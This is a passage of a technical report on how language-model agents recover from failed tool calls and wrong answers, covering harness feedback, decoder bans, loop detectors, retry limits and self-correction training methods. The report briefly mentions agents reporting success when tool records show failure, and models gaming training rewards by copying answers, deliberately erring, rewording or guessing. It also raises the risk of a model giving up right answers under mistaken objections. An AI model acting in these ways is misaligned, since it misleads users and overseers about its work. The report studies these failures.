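Another problem with clearing the history is that the effects of a failed attempt, such as changed files or sent messages, may remain. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes this objection in its title. If an agent renames a database column, fails at the next step and then loses its history, its next query will refer to a column that no longer exists.

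Resetting the environment along with the context avoids this mismatch. One strategy in *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the original files and starts with an empty message history, keeping only a written record of what the model learned in earlier attempts. For the tasks that restarted most often, this record grew to a few hundred lines. A harness can restore files in a test environment, but it cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email.

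### Where the model reads about the error

Woo and colleagues studied the opposite approach, in which the harness keeps the failed call and adds guidance that depends on the kind of error. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a dropped connection, the agent was told that retrying the same call should succeed. After an empty argument, it was told to call the tool again with the corrected value. If it lacked permission, it was told to stop and tell the user.

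They compared several ways of delivering this guidance. In some, the harness removed the failed call and its result, and in others it kept them and added a note in a new user message. The note always included the failed call's name and arguments, so even when the harness removed the original exchange, the model could still copy much of its text.

Removing the exchange caused a severe problem in Llama models, which failed to stop when they should have. Keeping the exchange and adding a new user message avoided this problem. Across all the constructed test cases, this did about as well as removal, though it was not the best choice for every model.

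On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, the note raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks. Some failures in those tasks silently corrupt data, and a harness can't add a note about an error it doesn't detect.

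The guidance in these tests told the model what to do next, so the results show how well models follow advice rather than how well they diagnose errors. Such advice does seem to help. Woo and colleagues cite a study in which feedback listing the permitted alternatives raised one model's repairs from 14 to 36 out of 50 tasks.

### Editing the faulty passage

A user can also correct the answer directly. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, tested a method in which the user edits the model's previous reply and the model continues from the edit:

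1. The user finds the first serious mistake and corrects it in the reply.
2. The user deletes the later text that depended on the mistake.
3. The model continues writing from the corrected passage.

In the date question from the start of this report, the model might reply, "March has 30 days, so there are 27 days left after 3 March, and 1 April is day 28." The user would change 30 to 31 and delete the rest of the sentence. The model would then continue from "March has 31 days". The old answer is no longer in the context, and the model doesn't have to work out which part of its reasoning the feedback refers to.

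Choi and colleagues replaced the human user with GPT-5-mini, which had the correct solution. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions for ten turns at a temperature of 0. Editing gave higher accuracy than feedback messages for every model and dataset. With editing, Gemma reached 53% on the science questions, almost twice its accuracy with messages. Editing also used 79.1% fewer tokens, because the conversation didn't grow and the model didn't rewrite the parts that were already right.

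With logic puzzles, the researchers could check whether the models corrected each item the feedback named. The models became less likely to make these corrections between the fifth and ninth turns when given ordinary messages. Editing worked better in these later turns but was sometimes worse at the start.

Choi and colleagues also removed the older turns but kept the latest answer and the feedback on it. The models still failed to use the feedback properly, and the researchers conclude that opening a new chat is not enough to fix the problem. But the latest wrong answer remained in the context, so this result applies to a user who pastes the old answer into a new chat, not to one who starts again without it.

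Editing is possible only if the user can find and correct the mistake and the software lets the model continue from a partly written reply. This method suits a teacher checking a derivation better than someone who knows only that a program crashes. The models tested were small, so larger ones may gain less.

### Banning failed calls at the decoder

A harness that controls the decoder can make it impossible for the model to write a particular string. Gumaan's algorithm stores the token sequence of every failed call and checks it before choosing each new token:

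1. Compare the tokens just written with each stored sequence, leaving out that sequence's last token.
2. If they match, set the probability of the last token to zero.
3. Choose the most probable token that remains.

Suppose the failed call was create_event(title='Review', day='Mon') and the correct call has 'Monday' in place of 'Mon'. Banning the first token would rule out both calls, because they begin the same way. Banning only the last token lets the model write the shared beginning and then end the call differently. The algorithm also stores a copy of each call with a space in front, because the space can change the first token.

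Exact repeats fell from 31% to 8% with the ban, which needs no extra tokens. The remaining repeats were in three of the 24 runs, and all were malformed text that the harness couldn't parse as a call. The model can produce the same visible text from different tokens, and the 32-token limit on replies can cut a call off before the ban applies.

The 8% probably overstates the ban's effectiveness. In one published run, the model tried to write a converted distance to a file and used an expression where the tool needed plain text. With the standard transcript, it repeated this call until it ran out of steps. With the ban, it kept the faulty expression and added an argument containing pieces of the error message. This may happen because the ban applies only to the last token, when the model has already written nearly the whole failed call and an extra argument is an easy way to continue.

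Gumaan's canonical comparison counts a call with an extra argument as new, so the canonical rate was also 8%, even though the model kept making the same mistake in that run.

This helps explain why the ban didn't raise the number of tasks solved. It gave the model more chances to try something different, but the model still had to find the right call. Some of its failures were also unrelated to repetition. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote prose, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting, where the harness expected a call. The token limit cut off another 5%. A larger model might make better use of the extra chances, but Gumaan didn't test one.

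### Raising the temperature and rejecting earlier answers

Jiang and colleagues tried two sampling remedies on Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The first was to raise the temperature by 0.15 after each failure, from 0 on the first attempt to 1.35 on the tenth. The answers became more varied, but accuracy hardly improved. Jiang and colleagues say there were too many possible answers for the extra variety to lead to the right one often.

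A slow rise also does little for a model that strongly prefers a wrong answer. The model in the earlier example gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, another wrong answer 5% of the time and the right answer 5% of the time. The table shows its probabilities at several points in the schedule, assuming that each answer is a single token and the feedback has no effect.

| Attempt | Temperature | Preferred wrong answer | Right answer |
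|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 98% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.90 | 93% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 1.35 | 81% | 9.5% |

With the schedule, this model would find the right answer within ten attempts 26% of the time, compared with 40% at a constant temperature of 1. The schedule does worse because its early attempts are made at temperatures where the answer can hardly change.

The second remedy kept the rising temperature and added a filter. On each retry, the solver generated 25 candidates, and the program removed those whose final answer had already failed. It then chose at random from the rest. If none were left, it chose at random from all 25 and so resubmitted a wrong answer.

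The filter gave clear gains over the rising temperature alone, on both multiple-choice and other tasks. Jiang and colleagues show the gains only in a chart and say their size varied. The method requires generating 25 times as many answers per retry, and accuracy still remained below the target on every dataset.

The multiple-choice results suggest why. If a question with four options is still unsolved after ten attempts, at least seven retries must have repeated a rejected letter, as calculated earlier. With this filter, a retry repeats a rejected letter only when all 25 candidates do. The model must have given the right letter very little probability on those questions, even after feedback and often at a high temperature. Filtering can't supply a right answer that the model never generates.

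On open questions, a random choice among new answers may pick another wrong one. A program with good tests could check all the new candidates, but this allows many more attempts, so a fair comparison would need the same number of independent attempts.

Both the filter and the decoder ban will force a model to abandon a correct answer if the harness records a user's mistaken objection as a failure.

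### How loop detectors work

Developers often use loop detectors to catch repetition after it has started. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that turns each call's tool name and arguments into a short fingerprint and looks for matches among the last 20 calls. It first warns the agent. If the same call appears again, it pauses the run and asks the user whether to allow the call or break the loop. The developers added it after agents repeatedly tried to read a file that didn't exist. Simple limits on the number of steps had been too coarse to catch this.

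*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar check, together with a hard limit on steps, such as 50, and a test for whether the agent's state has changed recently. The length of the window matters because a detector that only looks for matches up to five steps back will never catch an agent cycling through six different calls.

A detector that compares only the calls can raise false alarms, because an agent fixing a program may need to run the same test command after every edit. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat only if both the call and its result match an earlier step. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) found that tool names alone are not enough to distinguish useful repetition from a loop. The table shows what a detector would flag in five situations.

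| What the agent does | Is it stuck? | Tool name only | Name and arguments | Name, arguments and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a call and gets the same error | Yes | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Searches for something new each time | No | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Reruns a test after each edit, with new results | No | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Rewords a failed argument and gets the same error | Yes | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
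| Repeats a call whose error message includes the time | Yes | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |

No column is right in every row. Removing times and other changing details from the results would fix the last row, but the fourth row needs one of the semantic comparisons described earlier.

Agents that control a screen need different rules, because two clicks a few pixels apart can be the same action. *CANDID* (2026) flags repeated operations on one region of the screen, repeated scrolling or waiting, and alternating among a few actions. It then asks the model whether the proposed action would continue a loop, without revealing which rule was triggered, to avoid biasing the answer.

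Loops can take up most of a failed run. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated from the third time an agent takes the same action in the same state. Repeated steps made up 48%, 88% and 77% of the steps in failed tasks on three benchmarks for an agent called Jev. These shares are high partly because a stuck agent can keep going until it reaches its step limit. The same agent had chosen the right tool in all 200 cases of a separate test, so a good score on single choices doesn't rule out loops.

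A warning can break some loops. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, prompting the model after a loop was detected moderately reduced further loops. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes a system that runs genetic-sequencing software, reports that a message telling the model to summarise its work ended 12 of 14 loops, while the other two ran until they hit the call limit. But the RADAgent loops happened because the model didn't recognise that its task was complete. A model that has failed a task has no finished work to summarise, so the same message may help less.

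Many frameworks also have features for handling failed tool calls, which Woo and colleagues surveyed in October 2026. Google's ADK has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and asks the model to reflect on the failure. LangChain has components that handle errors and retry tools, and the OpenAI Agents SDK turns a tool's error into a message for the model. Claude Code lets developers add their own text to the context after a failed call. Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these features, so it isn't known how much they reduce repetition.

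### When to stop and report failure

Repeating a call is sometimes right, because a request that fails while a service is briefly unavailable may work a moment later. Open models often fail to retry in such cases. When Woo and colleagues had the tool's message report a temporary error without any guidance, five of the six models they report on repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. A harness that blocks every repeated call would prevent even those retries.

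The decision to retry therefore depends on the error:

| Error | What the harness should allow |
|---|---|
| Temporary, such as a dropped connection | A few identical retries, if repeating the action is safe |
| Correctable, such as an empty argument | Retries that change the faulty part |
| Beyond the agent's control, such as a missing permission | No retry, only a report to the user |
| Unclear, such as a missing file | A different approach or a report, depending on the task |

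Even after a temporary error, retrying can be risky if the action has side effects. A timeout doesn't prove that a payment failed, because the service may have processed it before the connection dropped. The harness should check whether the payment went through before allowing another attempt.

When attempts are wrong but raise no error, how many retries are worthwhile depends on how often later attempts succeed. In the earlier example, a model solves half of its tasks on 80% of attempts and never solves the rest. After one failure, a fresh attempt has a 13% chance of success, and after two failures only 3%. Most tasks that have failed twice are ones the model can't solve, so there is little point in a fifth or sixth attempt.

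Informative feedback can make more attempts worthwhile. On the domain-knowledge tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 made its largest gain on the fourth attempt, so a limit of two or three would have hidden much of its ability. Developers can measure the success rate at each attempt on their own tasks and set the limit where the expected gain no longer justifies another attempt.

A harness can also stop when attempts no longer produce anything new. *AgentLoop* (2026) describes a controller that tracks what a request still needs and what evidence the tools have returned. The controller uses this to decide whether to continue, answer with what it has, or stop, and it allows an agent to use the same tool again. For a wrong answer, a similar rule might allow one resubmission, then change the context or the sampling, and stop if the next attempt is still the same. No study here has tested this rule.

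Preventing repetition can make it more important to limit the number of steps an agent takes. Gumaan points out that an agent that keeps trying new actions after several failures may do more damage than one that gets stuck. Repeatedly trying to read a missing file is harmless, but trying different commands to delete a folder may not be.

When the run stops, the user needs to know that the task failed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent explain what it completed, why it couldn't finish and what the user could do next, such as supply a missing key. It should also save its state so that the task can continue later. The harness should add the last test or tool result from its own records, because agents sometimes report success when those records show failure.

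## Training models to change a wrong answer

An obvious remedy for a developer who can retrain a model is to show it many examples of mistakes followed by corrections. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind found that simple versions of this training can instead teach a model to leave its answer unchanged.

### Why examples of corrections are not enough

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Flash made two attempts at each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. After the first attempt, whether it was right or wrong, the prompt said that there might be an error and asked the model to correct it if so. The model had to judge for itself whether its answer was wrong, which is harder than correcting an answer after being told it is wrong.

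The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, using examples built from the model's own output. One method, STaR, keeps only conversations in which the model corrected itself. The other, Pair-SFT, takes a wrong answer and a right answer to the same problem and joins them as if the model had given the wrong one first and then the right one. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes. The last two columns of the table are shares of all 500 test problems.

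| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe (described below) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

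None of the fine-tuned models corrected many more wrong answers than the original, and the last Pair-SFT model corrected none. The fine-tuned models often made no edits to their first attempt.

Another problem was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. During training, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting first attempts sampled from the original model but worse at correcting its own. Similarly, in coding tests, Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success rate at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But on a different benchmark, where the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second. Like Gumaan's games study, these results suggest that tests with planted mistakes can be a poor guide to how a model handles its own.

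### How reinforcement learning also collapses

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on the mistakes it currently makes. Kumar and colleagues tried an ordinary version that rewarded a correct second attempt. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model quickly learned to keep its first answer most of the time.

They argue that a model can earn this reward either by learning to find and fix its mistakes or by learning to give the best possible first answer and then copy it. If it learns to solve nearly all the training problems on the first attempt, copying earns almost the full reward. Learning to correct mistakes would help more on new problems, but the reward on the training problems doesn't favour it.

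### The two stages of SCoRe

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) to make copying less attractive. In the first stage, the model gets a reward for a right second answer and a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model:

objective = E[r₂] − β × KL(current first answers ‖ original first answers)

Here r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Since the model can't improve its first answers much, it has to earn the reward by improving its second ones.

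In the second stage, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them:

reward for the second attempt = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

The researchers recommend a value of α above 1. With α = 2, the totals for both attempts are:

| First answer | Second answer | Total without the bonus | Total with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
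| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

According to the table, a model could earn the most by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

For a given first answer, the bonus multiplies the difference in reward between a right and a wrong second answer by 1 + α, so the second attempt counts for more in training. It does not change which second answer is best, and it does not distinguish a repeated wrong answer from a new wrong one, since both receive a reward of 0.

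### What SCoRe improved

The paper reports that SCoRe improved self-correction in mathematics by 15.6 percentage points. Without training, accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts, and with SCoRe it rose by 4.4. Most of that improvement came from the model keeping answers that were already right. The share of problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell by 14.4 points, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points, from 23 problems to 29.

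There were also fewer wrong answers left to correct. The original model fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and SCoRe fixed 14.5%, so more than 85% of SCoRe's stayed wrong. The figures don't show how many of those repeated the same wrong answer.

The coding result is better evidence that a model can learn to fix mistakes. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the original model corrected 17% of its wrong programs, while the SCoRe model corrected 32%. The SCoRe model's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, although it was trained on different tasks.

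Both stages seem to matter. In mathematics, the gain from the first attempt to the second fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. When the researchers trained the model on single attempts only, its first answers were slightly better (61.8%), but its accuracy fell by 2.4 points on the second attempt. They trained for only one round of correction, so the results are limited evidence about a third or fourth attempt.

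### Retrying only after a failure

Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, found a simpler way to avoid rewarding a model for copying its previous answer, which is to let it retry only after a wrong one. During training, a program checks each answer against the known solution. The exchange ends if the answer is right; otherwise, the program tells the model that it is wrong and asks it to try again.

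In SCoRe's setting, a model that gets 60% of its first answers right and always repeats them also gets 60% of its second answers right. In the multi-attempt setting, repeating the first answer never produces a correct retry, because the model retries only after a wrong answer. Chung and colleagues therefore used a standard training algorithm with no special stages.

Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B on 8,000 mathematics questions. For each question, the program randomly set a limit of one to five attempts and told the model how many it had left. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the correct format earned −0.5, and anything else earned −1. The reward for a right answer was the same on every attempt so that the model would be free to explore early on.

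The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | One attempt allowed | Two attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Several attempts per question | 45.6% | 52.5% |
| One attempt per question | 42.3% | 43.2% |

After multi-attempt training, the model corrected about 13% of its wrong first answers on the second attempt, compared with less than 2% after ordinary training. Most of the benefit came from the second attempt, since allowing four attempts raised accuracy only to 53.8%.

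The multi-attempt model's advantage on the first attempt is much less certain than its gain on the second. On the first attempt, it did better on AIME and AMC, two small sets of competition problems, but worse on the larger MATH and OlympiadBench. The evidence for the second-attempt gain is stronger, though it comes from one small model.

### The "Try Again" method

Liu and colleagues use a similar exchange, with only "try again" as feedback, but change the reward. Their method, Unary Feedback as Observation, turns an ordinary dataset of questions and answers into conversations. A program compares the model's final answer with the one in the dataset and, if they differ, tells the model to try again, up to a limit on turns, so nobody has to write corrections. In one published example, a trained model had to add up all the positive integers n for which (n + 18)/n is an integer. It first answered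 "18 and 1". After being told to think again, it listed all six divisors of 18, and on its third turn it added them to get the correct answer, 39.

Each extra turn multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor γ. The researchers used γ = 0.5, so a right answer earns 1 on the first turn, 0.5 on the second and 0.25 on the third. (One formula in the paper would halve each of these, but the published conversations show 0.25 on the third turn.) The researchers compared this schedule with a linear decline and a constant reward. All three led to similar success rates, but the halving schedule cut the number of turns by about 10%.

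They also subtract a penalty for repeated answers:

penalty = λ × (1 − E / T)

T is the number of turns in the conversation, E is the number of effective answers, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table uses λ = 0.5 as an example.

| Conversation of five turns | Reward for solving | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five identical wrong answers | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Five different wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
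| Four identical wrong answers, then the right one | 0.06 | 0.3 | −0.24 |
| Four different wrong answers, then the right one | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

At this setting, a model that repeats itself and then solves the problem late in a conversation receives less reward than one that gives five different answers and never solves it. A smaller λ or a slower decline in the reward would change this.

### Results of the "Try Again" method

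The paper reports that the method raised success within five attempts by up to 14%, compared with five independent attempts by a model trained in the ordinary way on single answers. In its main table, gains ranged from 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points on mathematics problems like those used in training, across five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-3B, success rose from 79.7% to 88.5%, which cut the share of unsolved problems by about 43%.

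Performance improved on most other tasks too, but not all. When the researchers trained the same model on trivia-style questions instead, its success rate on school mathematics was lower with the new method (85.0%) than with ordinary training (89.1%).

Models trained and tested with a "try again" message reached a peak success rate more than 8% higher than models given a blank message. The exact wording of the message made little difference. Training with ten turns per question instead of five brought no clear gain in five-turn tests.

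The share of effective answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training, but the repetition penalty's contribution is unknown because there is no matching run without it. Some of the rise could come from the conversations alone, because repeating a wrong answer can never earn the reward for solving the problem. Chung and colleagues used no such penalty, and their model still learned to make better use of a second attempt.

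The multiple-choice results suggest that the trained models still repeated themselves. After the new training, Qwen2.5-3B solved only 52.3% of GPQA questions within five turns. Five random guesses, repeats allowed, would solve 76% of these four-option questions. As with Jiang and colleagues' GPQA results, the model must have resubmitted rejected options many times, unless the program often failed to read its answers. Training it on mathematics had not taught it a general rule against resubmitting rejected answers.

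### Penalising errors that recur during training

*The Past Is Not Past*, by contrast, tries to reduce repetition across a whole training run. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, describe a method called MEDS (Memory-Enhanced Dynamic Reward Shaping), which keeps a record of the wrong answers a model has given to each question, groups similar ones together and penalises a new wrong answer according to the size of its group:

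adjusted reward = r − min(α log(n + 1), β)

Here n is the number of answers in the group, α controls how fast the penalty grows and β is its maximum. For two of the three models tested, α was 0.1 and β was 0.2. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a group of two is 0.11, and it reaches its maximum at a group of seven. Since the model writes 16 answers each time a question comes up, the penalty for a common error can reach the maximum almost immediately. After that, it stays the same even if the error becomes more common.

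MEDS groups answers using the model's internal signals. A language model computes each token in a series of layers, and a program can measure how strongly each layer favours a given token. MEDS records these values for the first token of the final answer and treats answers with similar values as similar errors.

The table compares MEDS with DAPO, the training algorithm it builds on, using averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

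| Model | One attempt, DAPO | One attempt, MEDS | 128 attempts, DAPO | 128 attempts, MEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% | 52.5% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.6% | 56.5% | 82.9% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.1% | 66.7% | 80.2% | 84.6% |

The paper measures its headline gain of 4.13 points on one attempt against the untrained version of the smallest model, because DAPO had made that model worse. When the researchers put all wrong answers to a question in one group, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.1%, slightly lower than with DAPO. This suggests that the grouping matters, although the differences are small.

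MEDS's groups are rough. It agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on whether two wrong answers contained the same kind of error for 61% of pairs. Putting every answer in one group gave 45% agreement, which implies that calling every pair different would have given about 55%.

In one published case, three solutions reached the same wrong answer, 1342, but MEDS put one of them in a different group because its reasoning differed. This grouping may be useful for training, but a user would still get the same wrong answer three times. *The Past Is Not Past* tests only independent attempts, so it doesn't show whether the method makes a model less likely to resubmit a wrong answer after feedback.

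### Rewarding new solutions only when they are right

ExTra, the method by Hu and colleagues, turns the novelty measure described earlier into a training bonus. It builds on GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group is right, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. The bonus gives training a reason to prefer some of them:

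bonus = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to an earlier solution), if the answer is right; otherwise 0

A right solution gets a bonus of 0.1 if its closest match has a similarity of 0.9, and 0.4 if the similarity is 0.6. The method adds the bonus after comparing each answer with its group, so that novelty can't distort the comparison between right and wrong answers.

When every answer in a group is wrong, none gets a bonus. ExTra then takes a partial solution that the model wrote with relatively little uncertainty and has the model continue it in a later round.

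On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 52.0% on one attempt after training with ExTra and 47.1% after training with GRPO. Within 16 attempts, which were again independent and had no feedback between them, it solved 73.2% with ExTra and 66.4% with GRPO. Most of the improvement came from the bonus, which alone gave 51.1% and 70.6%. But making the bonus five times as large reduced the scores to 41.6% and 60.9%, well below the GRPO scores.

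### Charging for each submission

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSeer*, trained a search agent that can submit several answers to the same question. After each submission, the agent receives a score for how closely its answer matches the words of the right one. If the score is too low, it can search again and submit another answer. The reward falls with the number of submissions, T:

reward = r × α^T

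Here r is the score, from 0 to 1, and α is at most 1. With α = 0.9, a perfect answer earns a reward of 0.9 on the first submission and 0.73 on the third. Resubmitting a partly right answer without improving it therefore lowers the reward. An answer with a score of 0 earns nothing however often the agent submits it, so the formula does not discourage repeating a completely wrong answer.

WebSeer, a 14-billion-parameter model, correctly answered 72.3% of questions on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and 90.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. To test the effect of resubmission, the researchers trained another version that could submit only once. In this comparison, where both versions scored below the figures above, accuracy was 70.9% with resubmission and 67.3% without it on HotpotQA, and 78.9% and 76.0% on SimpleQA. Each test had about 500 questions,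 so some of this difference could be due to chance.

In all of these tests, the agent could submit only one answer. The results therefore suggest that practising with several submissions improves the first answer, but they don't show how well the agent revises an answer after a low score.

Only some of these designs directly favor a new wrong answer over a repeated one, and only some of the studies tested the model on retries.

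| Method | Largest model trained | Does a repeated wrong answer earn less than a new wrong one? | Did the tests include retries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1.0 Pro (sizes not public) | No | Yes, after right and wrong answers |
| Multi-attempt training | 1.5 billion parameters | No | Yes, after wrong answers |
| "Try Again" | 7 billion | Yes | Yes, after wrong answers |
| MEDS | 8 billion | Yes, if it falls in a larger group | No |
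| ExTra | 1.7 billion | No | No |
| WebSeer | 14 billion | Not if the score is 0 | No |

### Escaping the penalty by rewording or guessing

A model can avoid a penalty for repeated answers without improving. If the training program compares strings, it counts "X = 2" and "2" as different answers, so the model could learn to change only the format. The "Try Again" method partly avoids this by comparing only the final answers, so rewording the reasoning doesn't help. For long written answers, the program would need one of the semantic comparisons described earlier, and training would then push the model to exploit that comparison's mistakes.

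ExTra provides some indirect evidence that the choice of comparison matters. When Hu and colleagues measured novelty by counting new four-word sequences instead of comparing embeddings, success within 16 attempts fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. They think the simpler measure rewarded paraphrases of the same solution. Success on a single attempt differed by only one percentage point.

Random guessing is harder to prevent, since guesses really are different answers. In the example with λ = 0.5, a model that can't solve a problem still gains 0.4 by giving five different guesses instead of repeating one. The declining reward doesn't discourage this, because it applies only when the model finds the right answer.

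Some of the reported gains could come from this kind of guessing. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, Qwen2.5-3B solved 66.8% of questions within five turns after ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, which is less than random guessing would achieve. After "Try Again" training it solved 85.2%. Trying more of the options could produce this improvement. Guessing is a much less likely explanation for the gains in mathematics, where a random number is rarely right.

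Giving the bonus only to right answers, as ExTra does, removes the reward for guessing. But it also removes any direct pressure to abandon a wrong answer, so it can't simply replace the penalty. Another option is to keep λ small, so that the penalty mainly affects the choice between answers the model considers about equally likely. Whether guessing is a problem also depends on how the answers are checked. A test suite can reject four bad programs in seconds, whereas a user may have to read four confident and unrelated explanations.

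### Learning that every objection is right

A more serious concern is that this training could make models give up right answers. In both the multi-attempt and "Try Again" methods, only wrong answers prompt a message to try again. Keeping the answer after such a message is therefore always a mistake, so the training doesn't reward checking whether the objection is sound.

Real users are less reliable. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users object to 90% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Then 18% of all answers are wrong and draw an objection, and 8% are right and draw one. Almost a third of the objections are mistaken, and a model that always changes its answer after an objection would abandon a right answer in each of those cases.

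WebSeer's training has a similar gap. Its early training examples include verdicts from a second model, but the researchers kept only the accurate ones. The scores in the later stage are also reliable because they come from the known answers.

The claim that such training leads to capitulation is inferred from how the training works, not measured. Chung et al. and Liu et al. report how often their models recover from wrong answers, but not what the models do when told that a right answer is wrong. This would be fairly easy to test with the same models and questions.

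SCoRe partly addresses the risk that a model will also change right answers. It trains the model to retry after right answers as well as wrong ones, and it cut the share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one from 15.8% to 1.4%. But its prompt said only that there might be an error, so the results don't show how the model would respond to the greater pressure of a user insisting that its answer is wrong.

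Developers could add mistaken objections to the training data and reward the model for keeping right answers. But this makes copying worthwhile again. Suppose a model can't tell sound objections from mistaken ones, and can correct 13% of its wrong answers, as in the multi-attempt study. If it always keeps its answer, it is right whenever the objection is mistaken, while if it always changes its answer, it is right after 13% of the sound objections. Keeping the answer is therefore the better policy once more than about 11% of objections are mistaken.

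The mixture therefore helps only if the model can learn to check its answers. It is more likely to learn this in mathematics and code, where it can redo a calculation or trace a program, than on questions about obscure facts. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, training a model to hold its right answers also made it worse at correcting wrong ones.

The risk is smaller for a coding agent that gets feedback only from reliable tests, because nearly every failure message is true. It would be greater for a model trained this way and then used as a chat assistant, because some users who tell it to try again will be wrong.
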